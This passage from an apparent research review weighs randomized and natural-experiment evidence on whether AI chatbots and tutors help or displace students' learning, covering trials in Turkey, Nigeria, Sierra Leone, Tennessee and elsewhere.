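The effects of phone bans may also differ by age. Allcott and colleagues found a gain of about 0.024 SD in high-school mathematics and slightly negative effects in middle schools. They suggest that younger pupils may swap phones for other distractions, and that middle schools bear the burden of enforcing a ban but see a smaller drop in phone use. Suspensions rose by about 16% in the first year. However, Burland and colleagues found no significant difference between elementary, middle and high schools.

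The American pouch studies have not found the larger gains for low achievers that Beland and Murphy reported. Burland and colleagues did find that fewer pupils had large losses in reading over a year, whatever their starting score. They suggest that phones set some easily distracted pupils back in a given year, and that these pupils are not always the weakest readers. This is only an interpretation, since the researchers did not observe which pupils had been distracted.

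Weaker phone rules have smaller effects. In *A year later, what teens tell us about school cellphone bans* (Silver, Rapaport and Polikoff, 2026), teenagers reported more phone use at school as the 2025–26 school year went on, although nearly all schools had some kind of ban. The increase was smallest where the rules were strictest. Burland and colleagues also estimated gains of 0.015 to 0.019 SD in some subjects after statewide bans, but scores in those states were already on a different path before the bans, so the parallel trends assumption looks doubtful.

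### Access, use and type of use

In studies of AI, access, use and type of use are three different treatments. The Californian lottery and the Romanian vouchers both gave children access to a computer, but children in the two studies used them differently. Pupils in Peru's One Laptop per Child programme were meant to take their laptops home, but only 40% did. Fairlie and Robinson report that some principals and parents feared that nobody would replace a lost or broken laptop.

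A simple formula connects the three:

Effect of access = share of pupils whose use changed × average effect on those pupils

The average in turn depends on how many pupils use the tool in each way. Suppose a district gives chatbot licences to 100 pupils and none to another 100. Among the pupils without licences, 60 already use a free chatbot. Among those with licences, 80 use a chatbot, so the licences change use for only 20 pupils. Ten of these 20 ask for finished answers and lose 0.30 SD each, while the other ten ask for hints and gain 0.10 SD each.

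Effect of access = 0.20 × (0.5 × −0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10) = −0.02 SD

A trial would need a very large sample to distinguish −0.02 from zero, so the district might reasonably announce that chatbots do no harm, although ten pupils suffered a substantial loss. The 60 pupils in each group who would have used a chatbot anyway contribute nothing to the estimate, even if chatbots harm all of them. Studies of bans have the same problem. If a school blocks chatbots on its own network and pupils use them at home, its scores reflect the effect of the block and reveal very little about the effect of chatbots.

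## Experiments that let students practise with AI and test them without it

Researchers can avoid the problem of unsupervised chatbot use at home by running the practice session themselves. They randomly assign students to practise with or without AI, then give everyone the same test without it. Both groups practise for the same number of minutes, which rules out time displacement. If the AI group does worse on the test by more than chance would explain, its members learned less from those minutes. This is effort displacement, and this design measures it more directly than any other.

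### What calculators did to arithmetic

Researchers studied calculators in the same way, by having pupils practise with the device and then testing them without it. Hembree (1984) pooled 79 reports on calculators in schools in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*. When pupils used calculators alongside ordinary teaching, the average pupil's paper-and-pencil skills improved in every grade except the fourth. Sustained use in Grade 4, when children are nine or ten, appeared to damage basic skills.

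*Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) updated this work with 53 later studies and separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that did not. On tests that allowed them, pupils of every age and ability who had been taught with calculators did better than those taught without. On tests without calculators, paper-and-pencil skills improved for weaker pupils in all grades and for average high-school pupils, but did not change for average pupils up to Grade 8 or strong pupils of any age. Problem solving improved in all grades.

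A negative result in one grade out of as many as thirteen could be due to chance, and Ellington's summary contains no such exception. But Grade 4 is a likely place for displacement to show up, because nine-year-olds are still learning written multiplication and division, which a calculator can do for them.

The calculator results are only partly reassuring about AI. Ellington found so few studies of whether skills lasted that the results were not statistically significant, and there were too few studies of whether skills carried over to new problems to analyse. A calculator also does less of the work than a chatbot. A child solving a word problem with a calculator still has to decide which number to divide by which, whereas a child with a chatbot can paste in the whole problem.

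### Three groups in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school. The pupils were in grades 9 to 11, roughly 14 to 17 years old. Over the autumn term of 2023, each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's curriculum.

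In every session, a teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already covered and solved an example or two on the board. Pupils then worked through practice problems, the only part that differed between groups. Finally, they took a closed-book, closed-laptop exam in which each problem closely matched one from the practice. Marks from both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' grades.

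During practice, the control classes had their textbooks and notes. A second group of classes also got laptops with a GPT-4 chat window much like ChatGPT. A third group got the same window, but the researchers gave the model the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers, and told it to give hints but never the full answer. When a pupil asked for the answer, it typically asked what the pupil had tried.

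The school places pupils at random in its ordinary classes but not in its honours classes, which the researchers left out. They assigned whole classes to the three conditions and hired outside graders so that teachers' opinions of their pupils would not affect the marks.

| Group | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score without help, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
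| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint-giving version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

During practice, the plain chatbot raised scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group. The control group's average was low, so the loss was 5.4 points out of 100, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Based on the standard error, the plausible range is roughly 1 to 10 points. The scores for both AI groups are adjusted for pupils' earlier grades.

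The hint-giving version had almost no effect on exam scores, and the same calculation rules out a loss of more than about 3 points or a gain of more than about 2. Pupils with hints scored more than twice as many marks in practice as the control group, but learned no more than pupils with a textbook.

### What the chat records showed

A chatbot could lower exam scores by teaching pupils wrong methods or by doing the work for them. The first was a serious possibility in 2023. Bastani and colleagues sent the plain chatbot its users' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it answered correctly only 51% of the time.

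If the chatbot's mistakes had misled pupils, the pupils should have done worst on the exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong. Bastani and colleagues found no sign of this for method errors, which were most of the mistakes, and only a borderline link for arithmetic errors. Pupils also lost about as many practice marks from the chatbot's arithmetic errors as from its method errors, although teenagers who read the solutions should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily. This suggests that many were copying without reading.

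The pupils' messages are consistent with this. Pupils with the plain chatbot mostly asked for the answer or pasted in the question. Those with the hint-giving version sent more messages, spent 13% more time with it, and over the four sessions increasingly offered their own attempts or asked for help with a step.

Despite the loss, pupils who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam than the control group. Those who had used the hint-giving version thought they had done significantly better.

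Pupils in the Turkish experiment took the exam straight after practising, and the retrieval-practice experiments showed that immediate test results can be misleading. There was no later test, so we don't know how the loss changed over time. It might have grown, since the control pupils had done more of their own recalling and reasoning, or it might have vanished once pupils revised for their end-of-term exams.

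### American undergraduates who learned more

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes report the opposite result. They recruited 211 undergraduates, aged 20 on average, at Middlebury College in the United States in spring 2025. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing, topics most of them knew little about, and to write an essay of about 500 words. Half the computer labs, chosen at random, allowed AI and had ChatGPT open on every screen. The other labs had Google and Wikipedia, and banned AI.

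Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, they came back for a ten-question test and a new essay on the same topic, again without help. The researchers had not told them about the later tests, and only 5% had looked anything up in between.

Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher on the immediate test than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 SD) ahead. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. About 30% of the students who could use AI chose not to, so the estimated immediate gain for those who did was larger, at 0.41 SD.

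It is uncertain how much of the gain lasted, because the estimates differ between versions of the paper that report the same experiment. In the March 2026 version, the gain was 0.25 SD immediately and 0.27 SD a week later. In the July version, it was 0.27 SD both times. In the October version, it fell by a quarter over the week, from 0.28 SD to 0.21 SD.

Contractor and Reyes attribute the gain to how students spent their time. Both groups worked for about 33 of the 35 minutes, but the AI group spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching for information. These students also enjoyed the task more. In the researchers' model, students learn from both reading and writing. A chatbot's explanations help them learn more from each minute of reading, but having it write the essay removes a reason to work, because their own knowledge no longer makes the essay better. On this account,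 the benefit of the explanations outweighed the harm of the essay-writing for the average student at Middlebury.

The essay results fit this account. A research assistant read the chat logs and classified 61% of the AI users as working with the chatbot, mostly by asking for explanations, 9% as having it do the work, 27% as doing both, and a few as only chatting off topic. The students who had it do the work handed in essays rated 1.5 SD better than the control group's. A week later, writing alone, they were 0.14 SD behind, a gap well within the range of chance. Students who had mainly asked for explanations wrote slightly better essays than the control group both times, though these differences were also within the range of chance, and they were still 0.24 SD ahead on the test.

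This group is only six or seven students, 9% of the roughly 70 who used AI. In the July version, a language model did the sorting and put 32% of users in the group. The group's advantage in essay quality disappeared after a week in both versions, but the size of the drop depended on who did the sorting.

Middlebury students who had used AI judged its effect more accurately than the Turkish pupils did. They guessed that it had raised their scores on the later test by 3.0 points, close to the actual gain of 3.9. Students who had not been allowed AI thought it would have raised theirs by 25.5 points.

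### Fifteen minutes with an assistant

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three shorter experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In two of them, participants worked through a series of fraction problems, some with a sidebar assistant that already had the solutions and would give one if they typed "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

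In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve earlier problems, and people who could not do fractions could reach three by using the assistant's answers. So weak participants stayed in the AI group but were dropped from the control group. Liu and colleagues spotted this and ran a larger experiment in which they used an unaided pretest to decide who stayed. The gap in problems solved shrank to 0.20 SD, with 71% solved in the AI group and 77% in the control group. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant.

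A third, smaller experiment used reading comprehension questions. The AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly, compared with 89% for the control group. The AI group also skipped more often (8% against 1%).

Two explanations for this result are more likely than adults forgetting how to add fractions after fifteen minutes with a chatbot. First, the control group had just done eleven problems alone, with the right answer shown after each mistake, so they were better warmed up. Second, people who had been getting instant answers may have found the unaided problems tedious and not bothered, particularly as their results had no consequences for them. Liu and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, in which quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. They also accept that the effect might disappear within hours. A short-lived effect would still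 matter if it returned each time a child switched from a chatbot to a textbook, but no one has tested whether it does.

The assistant's answers were correct, so a chatbot can leave people worse off once they lose access to it even if it makes no mistakes. This also matters for interpreting the Turkish result.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants | What the AI could supply | What earned a reward | Result without AI |
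|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Pupils aged about 14 to 17 | Solutions to the kind of problem in the exam | Practice and exam marks | About 0.2 SD lower, same session |
| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates, average age 20 | Explanations of a new topic, and an essay | Test answers and essay quality | 0.28 SD higher at once, 0.21 SD a week later |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Adults | Solutions to the kind of problem in the test | Nothing | 0.20 SD lower, minutes later |

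Adults in the online experiments lost about as much as the Turkish teenagers, so age doesn't seem to explain the difference in results. Ability could matter more. Middlebury is selective, and its students averaged 1386 out of 1600 on the SAT. Even there, students in the bottom quarter by college grades gained only 0.05 SD from AI, against 0.19 to 0.29 SD for the rest, according to the July version of the paper. But these groups are small, and Bastani and colleagues found little evidence that the effect varied between kinds of pupil in Turkey.

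The type of task explains more of the difference in results. In the Turkish classrooms and the online experiments, the test required people to do what the AI had been doing for them. The Middlebury test covered facts and ideas that students could learn from reading, which they could still do when the chatbot wrote for them. A student who had ChatGPT draft a paragraph about carbon capture still had time to find out what carbon capture was, while a pupil who had it solve an equation had skipped the whole exercise. This fits the idea of answer offloading and implies that the same chatbot could help with a history topic and harm long division. No one has yet tested this by giving the same children both tasks.

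The experiments also differed in their incentives. The Turkish pupils earned marks for correct practice answers, which gave them a reason to copy. At Middlebury, each correct test answer and each point for essay quality earned a ticket in a prize draw, worth under a dollar on average. The test tickets rewarded learning, but the essay tickets gave students some reason to copy, because a good essay earned them whoever wrote it. In the online experiments, nothing depended on the answers, but people still copied. About 61% of the AI group in the second experiment said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers.

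Benedek and Sziklai (2025), in *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes*, think incentives are the main reason studies disagree, and argue that only real grades show how students behave. They tried to run an experiment with real grades in a university applied mathematics course in Budapest in spring 2025. Half of roughly 100 students could use AI in classes and exams, and half could not. After each test, the lower-scoring group received extra points to bring its average up to the other's.

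Students protested, about a dozen went to the press, and one wrote to the government. Shortly before the exams, the university let everyone use AI. One student complained that "no amount of bonus points can make up for the extra hours" of study. The student assumed that those with AI would not put in those hours.

The experiment could no longer test its original question. All the students still took a true-or-false test on paper, without AI. The original AI group did slightly better, with 30.1 correct answers out of 50 against 27.7. Guessing every answer would give 25 on average. If students guessed whenever they did not know, the AI group knew about ten answers and the other group about five.

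Benedek and Sziklai conclude that AI use cut students' knowledge by 20 to 40 percentage points compared with earlier years, but the evidence does not support this. The earlier students took different exams, and students could get a top grade with no marks on this test, so the low scores may reflect a lack of effort. The study does show how hard it is to withhold AI from half of a class when grades are at stake.

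### Did the type of use cause the difference?

How people used the AI is another possible explanation. At Middlebury and in the second online experiment, people who mainly asked for explanations or hints scored higher on the tests without AI than people who mainly had the AI do the work. But in both studies the researchers randomised only access to AI, and participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have been less able or less interested to begin with.

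The second online experiment shows how strong this selection can be. Participants who said they had used the assistant for answers solved 65% of the final problems, 12 points below the control group, while those who said they had not used it solved 89%, 12 points above the control group. Neither the non-users nor the control group had help from AI, so AI cannot explain the second gap. It must come from chance or from differences in who chose not to use the assistant. The unaided pretest had found no significant differences between these groups, so even a study that measures prior skill can miss what separates them.

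Better evidence comes from experiments that steer randomly chosen students towards a particular kind of use. Contractor and Reyes list six such experiments. Some gave students a chatbot that withheld answers, and others gave them written guidance or required them to take notes. In four of the six, these students later scored between 0.13 and 0.78 SD higher on tests than students who used the same AI in the ordinary way.

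One of the four estimates comes from the Turkish experiment, where pupils who used the hint-giving version scored 0.18 SD higher in the exam than pupils who used the plain chatbot. Pupils with hints did no better than pupils with books, so the hints prevented a loss but did not improve learning. The other estimates also compare one way of using AI with another, so they do not show whether steered students learned more than they would have without AI. School trials of purpose-built tutors can address that question.

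In one of the two exceptions, a tutor that guided students step by step did not improve their knowledge more than ChatGPT did. In the other, students given written guidance pasted fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam scores did not rise. This suggests that pasting did not cause the poor results, though the reduction may have been too small to affect scores.

### What short experiments leave out

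The longest gap between practice and test in these experiments was a week, but displacement could build up over years. Multiplying the loss in the Turkish experiment by the number of lessons in a school career would be a mistake, because teachers reteach and pupils revise. But a small loss in one session could still lead to a large one over a childhood.

Fixing how long students work makes these experiments easier to interpret but less like homework. The Middlebury students had nothing else to do in the lab, and Contractor and Reyes stress that their estimates capture learning per unit of time. At home, a student who finishes early can stop. If AI helps a child learn 25% more per minute but the child works for 20 minutes instead of 40, the child learns only about 63% as much, even though an experiment with fixed time would show a gain. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* instead follows eleven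 quarters of ordinary use on a commercial learning platform, giving up random assignment to see what students do when they choose how long to work.

Novelty could distort the results in either direction. The Turkish pupils used their chatbots less than a year after ChatGPT came out, and those with the hint-giving version were still changing how they used it in the fourth session. Teenagers who have had chatbots for years might be better at getting explanations from them, or quicker to get answers. More than 80% of Middlebury students already used AI, so novelty is less of a concern there.

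The largest gap is in age, as the youngest participants in the four AI experiments described here were Turkish ninth-graders, about 14 or 15 years old. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* cites one study in which primary pupils did better on word problems with a chatbot that adapted its hints to them, and describes the result as "promising but not yet generalisable evidence". For primary-school children, the closest evidence from tests taken without the tool is still the calculator research, including Hembree's result for Grade 4.

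## School trials of AI tutors

The hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish experiment prevented a loss but left pupils no better off than pupils who used books. Several school trials of AI tutors have found clear gains, and these trials are the strongest evidence that AI can add to children's skills. How much they show about displacement depends on what the comparison pupils did while the others used the tutor.

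### Twelve extra sessions in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial of an after-school English programme for first-year senior secondary pupils, aged about 15, in nine public schools in Benin City. Of those eligible, 52% volunteered, and a lottery assigned 657 to the programme and 671 to a control group that got no extra sessions. Over six weeks in the summer of 2024, pupils in the programme could attend twelve 90-minute sessions in a computer lab, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Teachers started each session with a prompt that told the chatbot to act as a tutor, then walked around keeping pupils on task.

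Everyone then took a paper test without the chatbot, and the lottery winners scored 0.31 SD higher. That test included questions on AI and digital skills, which only the winners had practised. The gain was 0.24 SD on the English questions alone, and 0.21 SD on the schools' end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the programme had. These are intention-to-treat effects, and the winners attended 72% of sessions on average, so regular attenders may have gained more.

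Only 64% of the winners and 50% of the control group took the final test. To check how much this could matter, De Simone and colleagues trimmed the best or worst scorers from the group with more test-takers, and the gain remained positive and significant. The result depends more on one large school, which supplied a third of the winners. Without it, the gain falls to 0.16 SD and is only borderline significant. They attribute this to the smaller sample, but that would mainly make the estimate less certain, and doesn't explain why it halved.

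De Simone and colleagues also calculate that a full school year of sessions would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD. The upper figure would put a middle-ranked pupil ahead of about 98% of classmates. That figure assumes that pupils learn as much in the seventieth session as in the seventh, which a twelve-session trial cannot show.

### What older software achieved

Software that adjusts exercises to each pupil's level had produced similar gains before chatbots existed. De Simone and colleagues cite a trial of after-school, technology-aided lessons for middle-school pupils in India. The lessons raised mathematics scores by 0.37 SD and Hindi scores by 0.23 SD in four and a half months. Pupils in experiments in China also improved in mathematics and Mandarin, including when they used the software during regular school hours. The Nigerian chatbot matched the Indian software's language gain in six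 weeks rather than four and a half months.

Supervision seems to matter as much as the software. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh that all had access to Khan Academy, a website of free lessons and exercises. The study, which did not involve an AI tutor, tested whether helping schools organise their use of the site would raise learning, and reported large gains.

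In the Nigerian trial, students who used the chatbot also got 18 hours of extra English, a trained teacher in the room and a fixed time to study. Isolating the chatbot's effect would have required a third group that had the same sessions with a teacher and a textbook instead.

### Why a gain over nothing leaves displacement open

Suppose, for illustration, that an hour a week with an AI tutor raises a pupil's test score by 3 points over a term. Four trials of the same tutor could report four different results, depending on what each trial compares the tutor with.

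| What the control group does in that hour | Control group's gain | Reported effect of the AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 points | +3 |
| Reads a textbook alone | 2 points | +1 |
| Uses the same exercises without AI | 3 points | 0 |
| Works in a small group with a teacher | 5 points | −2 |

Whether an AI tutor displaces children's skill development depends on what it replaces, and in the first trial it replaces almost nothing. A school that read only that trial might replace its small-group teaching with the tutor, and its pupils would end up 2 points worse off.

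The Nigerian pupils gave up something, perhaps chores or homework, and the 0.31 SD effect already reflects that. But they kept all their English lessons, so the trial can't show what happens when AI tutoring replaces lessons. It also can't detect harm from chatbots that both groups used at home, since that harm would lower both averages alike.

### Replacing ordinary lessons

In a better test, the time spent on AI comes out of existing lessons. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of this kind, run by Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI in 48 grade 7 and 8 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. They randomly chose half the classes to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Guided Learning is a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions instead of giving solutions. The other classes had their normal lessons.

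The AI classes finished 0.26 SD ahead (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Because the AI sessions replaced ordinary lessons, this is much stronger evidence against displacement than a gain from extra sessions would be. But qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so the replaced lessons may have been weaker than those in a richer country.

The AI and control classes also differed in how they were taught. Teachers planned each AI lesson around set goals, had pupils work in pairs and finished with a class discussion. Both groups of teachers had the same training, but the control classes carried on as usual. Time spent on mathematics may have differed too. Some AI classes logged more than 24 hours with Gemini, equal to their entire mathematics timetable for eight weeks, so they either used it in nearly every lesson or found extra time.

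Pupils who started with stronger mathematics skills gained more. The effect rose by about 0.2 SD for each SD of initial skill, so a pupil one SD below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD.

The gain was smaller in the United States, where the alternative to the AI tutor was better resourced. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils who were behind in mathematics already attended daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, these sessions switched to Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and withholds answers. The other grades kept their usual mix of small-group teaching and practice software without a chatbot.

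The switch raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year. According to Oreopoulos and Low, that is about what pupils gain from practising on Khan Academy without AI. Their estimate for practice alone comes from non-randomised research, which may be less reliable. *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026), for example, used three years of records on more than 200,000 students in districts that had licensed a Khan Academy product.

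There is less evidence on reading than on mathematics. The November 2026 update of the Stanford review, by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, includes two American studies of Coursemojo, an AI tool that questions sixth-graders about their reading and gives feedback on their writing. Pupils who used it scored higher on state reading tests than pupils with standard lessons, by about 8 points in the first study and 10.5 in the second. However, the second study found no significant difference on another reading test. Neither study assigned pupils at random, so the schools or teachers that took up the tool may have differed in other ways.

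### The same exercises without the AI

Researchers can isolate what an AI tutor adds by giving all pupils the same software and switching the tutor on for only some. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) did this with more than 6,000 Tennessee pupils in grades 6 to 8. All of them used a practice platform called NUMI, which had videos, exercises and worked solutions. The researchers randomly chose which pupils also had an AI tutor beside the exercise, and which had to get three answers in a row right before moving on.

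Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly, completing about one question fewer in the first exercise, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. On a short test a week later, they did not score significantly higher overall than pupils without the tutor.

One result was more favourable. Among pupils who had to get three problems in a row right, those with the tutor did about 3 percentage points better on the test question that matched the first exercise. This gain was only marginally significant and appeared on one of several questions, so it could be due to chance. But there was no such gain on the matching question from a topic the pupils had not practised, as we would expect if the tutor had helped with the practice. Oreopoulos and colleagues think the three-in-a-row rule gives pupils a reason to understand a hint, because they must solve the next problem alone.

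The experiment lasted one lesson, so it gives little reason to expect large gains or losses from a year of use. Still, it found no sign that pupils were worse off doing the exercises with an AI tutor that withholds answers than doing the same exercises without it.

### Against a textbook or a page of notes

*An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 60 high-school students from the Chicago area studied a textbook chapter on how the adolescent brain develops. Half read it as a PDF. The other half used Learn Your Way, an experimental Google platform that rewrites a chapter for the reader's grade and interests and adds quizzes, slides and audio. Three to seven days later, the Learn Your Way group scored 4.7 out of 6 on a short test and the PDF group scored 4.0, a difference of about half a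 standard deviation.

The Learn Your Way group also studied for longer, 31 minutes on average against 22. Heldreth and colleagues found no significant link between study time and scores, but with 30 students in each group they could easily have missed one. Every student on the platform also answered quiz questions, while the textbook group had none. Given the research on retrieval practice, quizzes on paper might have produced much of the gain. Getting teenagers to study for nine more minutes and test themselves is useful, but the trial doesn't show that the platform taught more than a textbook with questions would have in the same time.

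Walker and colleagues summarise a trial by Kreijkes and colleagues in which 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two passages with a chatbot, by taking notes, or with both. Taking notes demanded more effort, and pupils who did so, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. Yet pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. Because all the pupils studied the same passages, this is the clearest school-age case of an AI study aid doing worse than the activity it might replace.

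Walker and colleagues also cite four studies that found no immediate benefit from AI over ordinary materials or practice platforms. They describe this evidence as covering both schools and universities, but according to their summary table, the participants in all four studies were university students or other adults.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports small randomised trials of Medly, an AI tutor for the GCSE science exams that English pupils take at about 16. Pupils who used Medly wrote better extended answers than those who revised as usual. But some pupils dropped out, the follow-up was short, and usual revision is a vaguer comparison than a textbook because it may have involved very little work.

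### Against a human teacher

The hardest test for an AI tutor is a comparison with an expert human tutor. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and Eedi, a mathematics practice platform, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform offered help. For 91 randomly chosen pupils, the help was a written hint. The other 74 chatted online with a tutor. Each of their sessions was randomly assigned either to an expert who wrote the messages or to LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, which drafted messages for an expert to check.

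| Help after a wrong answer | Right on the second attempt at the same question | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

On the second attempt, pupils with either kind of tutor were more than 25 points ahead of those with hints. On the next topic, which they started without help, the lead was 5 to 10 points. Performance on the next topic is a better measure of learning, and a trial that measured only the second attempt would have greatly exaggerated the benefit of tutoring.

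LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors is uncertain, with a range from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. Experts approved or rewrote every LearnLM message and changed about a quarter of them, most often because the model kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. The trial therefore shows that an expert with AI help did at least about as well as an expert alone, but not how pupils would have done with LearnLM unsupervised. It also can't measure the effect of months with either kind of session, because the same pupils switched between the two.

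Walker and colleagues describe a German trial in which 391 pupils in grades 10 and 11 got feedback on English essays from either GPT-4 or teachers. The two groups' revisions and later writing did not differ significantly. Among adults, *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors. Its participants were mostly aged 18 to 23 and had years of practice at studying, so the result may not apply to children.

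### Reading partners for young children

Children who can't yet read need someone to read to them, so it's natural to compare an AI reading partner with an adult. In an experiment published in 2022, Ying Xu and colleagues had 117 children aged three to six listen to a story read by either an adult or a conversational agent, a program that talks with the child. For half the children in each group, the reader paused to ask questions about the story and respond to the answers. These conversations improved children's understanding of the story about as much with the agent as with the adult.

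That result is encouraging for a child who would otherwise hear the story with no conversation, or hear no story at all. But with about 30 children in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for the adult. It also measured understanding of only one story, and reading to a child every night for years may build vocabulary and a liking for books, which a single session can't show. Gentzkow and Shapiro's television results suggest that the children with the most to lose would be those whose parents already read to them.

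Getting young children to use such tools is another problem. Oreopoulos and Low describe research in American elementary schools where pupils had time set aside for an adaptive literacy platform but used it for only minutes a week. When human tutors encouraged them, they used it more, but their reading did not improve.

### When pupils don't use the tutor

Low use makes both benefits and harms hard to detect. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of an AI tutoring programme in which pupils were expected to complete two 30-minute sessions a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. If the full hour would change scores by 0.30 SD, up or down, and the effect were proportional to time, two minutes would change them by 0.01 SD, and a trial would probably report no effect.

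Khanmigo had the same problem, even though pupils used Khan Academy in compulsory sessions. Nearly all (96%) tried the tutor at least once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat the issue is that most students don't use it as they would a good tutor. Because pupils used the AI so little, the Tennessee trial is weak evidence about how regular conversation with an AI tutor affects children's skills.

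Use was much higher in Sierra Leone, where teachers built the tool into lessons and 69% of pupils reached the requested 12 hours. *Teaching with Gemini* gives two estimates of the gain for pupils who used it, and they are hard to reconcile. One is 0.38 SD for reaching 12 hours. The other is 0.016 SD per hour, or only 0.19 SD over 12 hours. The larger estimate is roughly the intention-to-treat effect divided by 0.69, the share of pupils who reached 12 hours, which assumes that pupils who fell short gained nothing.

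The intention-to-treat effect is usually the better guide for a school deciding whether to buy a tutor, since some of its pupils won't use the tutor either. To measure displacement, researchers need the effect on the pupils who do use it, but comparing keen users with everyone else would bring back the selection problem that trials are meant to avoid.

### Who ran the trials

Google helped run the trials in Sierra Leone and on Eedi, and its researchers led the one on Learn Your Way. In Sierra Leone, the team registered its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside company to write and score the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The Learn Your Way trial had weaker safeguards. Heldreth and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the direction they predicted. An ordinary two-sided test would raise their p-values from about 0.03 to about 0.06, just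 missing the usual threshold for significance. A companion Google paper, *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025), appears to report on the same 60 students, so the two papers should count as one trial.

Companies also tend to advertise the most flattering number. Google Cloud promotes the Sierra Leone result for pupils with at least 12 hours of use, a move from the 50th to the 64th percentile. The effect across all pupils in the AI classes was a move to the 60th. Eedi announced that AI with a human tutor "outperforms" human-only support, although the range of plausible differences between the two includes zero. Khan Academy did not design or run the Tennessee trial, but in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, its founder, Khan, chose to "anchor on" 0.14 SD, the estimate for a full year of active participation. That is about twice the effect of being assigned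 to the programme.

Company involvement doesn't explain most of the variation in results. The World Bank's trial in Nigeria was independent of Microsoft and found one of the largest gains, because its control group got no extra teaching. The smallest gains came from the Tennessee trials, which were independent too but compared AI tutors with remedial teaching or with the same exercises.

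## Natural experiments from the spread of AI chatbots

Most children who use AI for schoolwork choose their own chatbot and use it at home, without a teacher's planning. Two research teams have studied this use. Chatbots reached almost everywhere at about the same time, so the teams had no equivalent of the television licence freeze and needed other comparisons. In China, economists compared pupils who started using AI in different months with pupils who never started. In the United States, researchers compared mathematics problems that fit into a chatbot's text box with problems that don't.

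### One Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 (roughly ages 12 to 18) in a county of more than a million people in central China. The local education bureau gave the researchers marks from closed-book exams held monthly over 30 months in seven to nine subjects, as well as marks for weekend homework. Pupils downloaded and submitted the homework on an online platform, which recorded both times, so the researchers could work out how long each assignment took.

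In late June 2025 the bureau asked the pupils when they had first used generative AI. Teachers had told them to look up the registration dates in their apps before answering, and more than 96% responded. Almost none had used AI in autumn 2022, but about 80% had by June 2025. The most popular tools were general-purpose Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

Strömberg and colleagues used difference-in-differences, with a separate comparison for each starting month. The numbers in this example are invented, but they use the researchers' scale, where 100 is the average score of pupils not using AI.

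| Average exam score | September 2024 | March 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils who started using AI in October 2024 | 101 | 83 | −18 |
| Pupils who never used AI | 100 | 102 | +2 |
| Estimated effect of AI | | | −20 |

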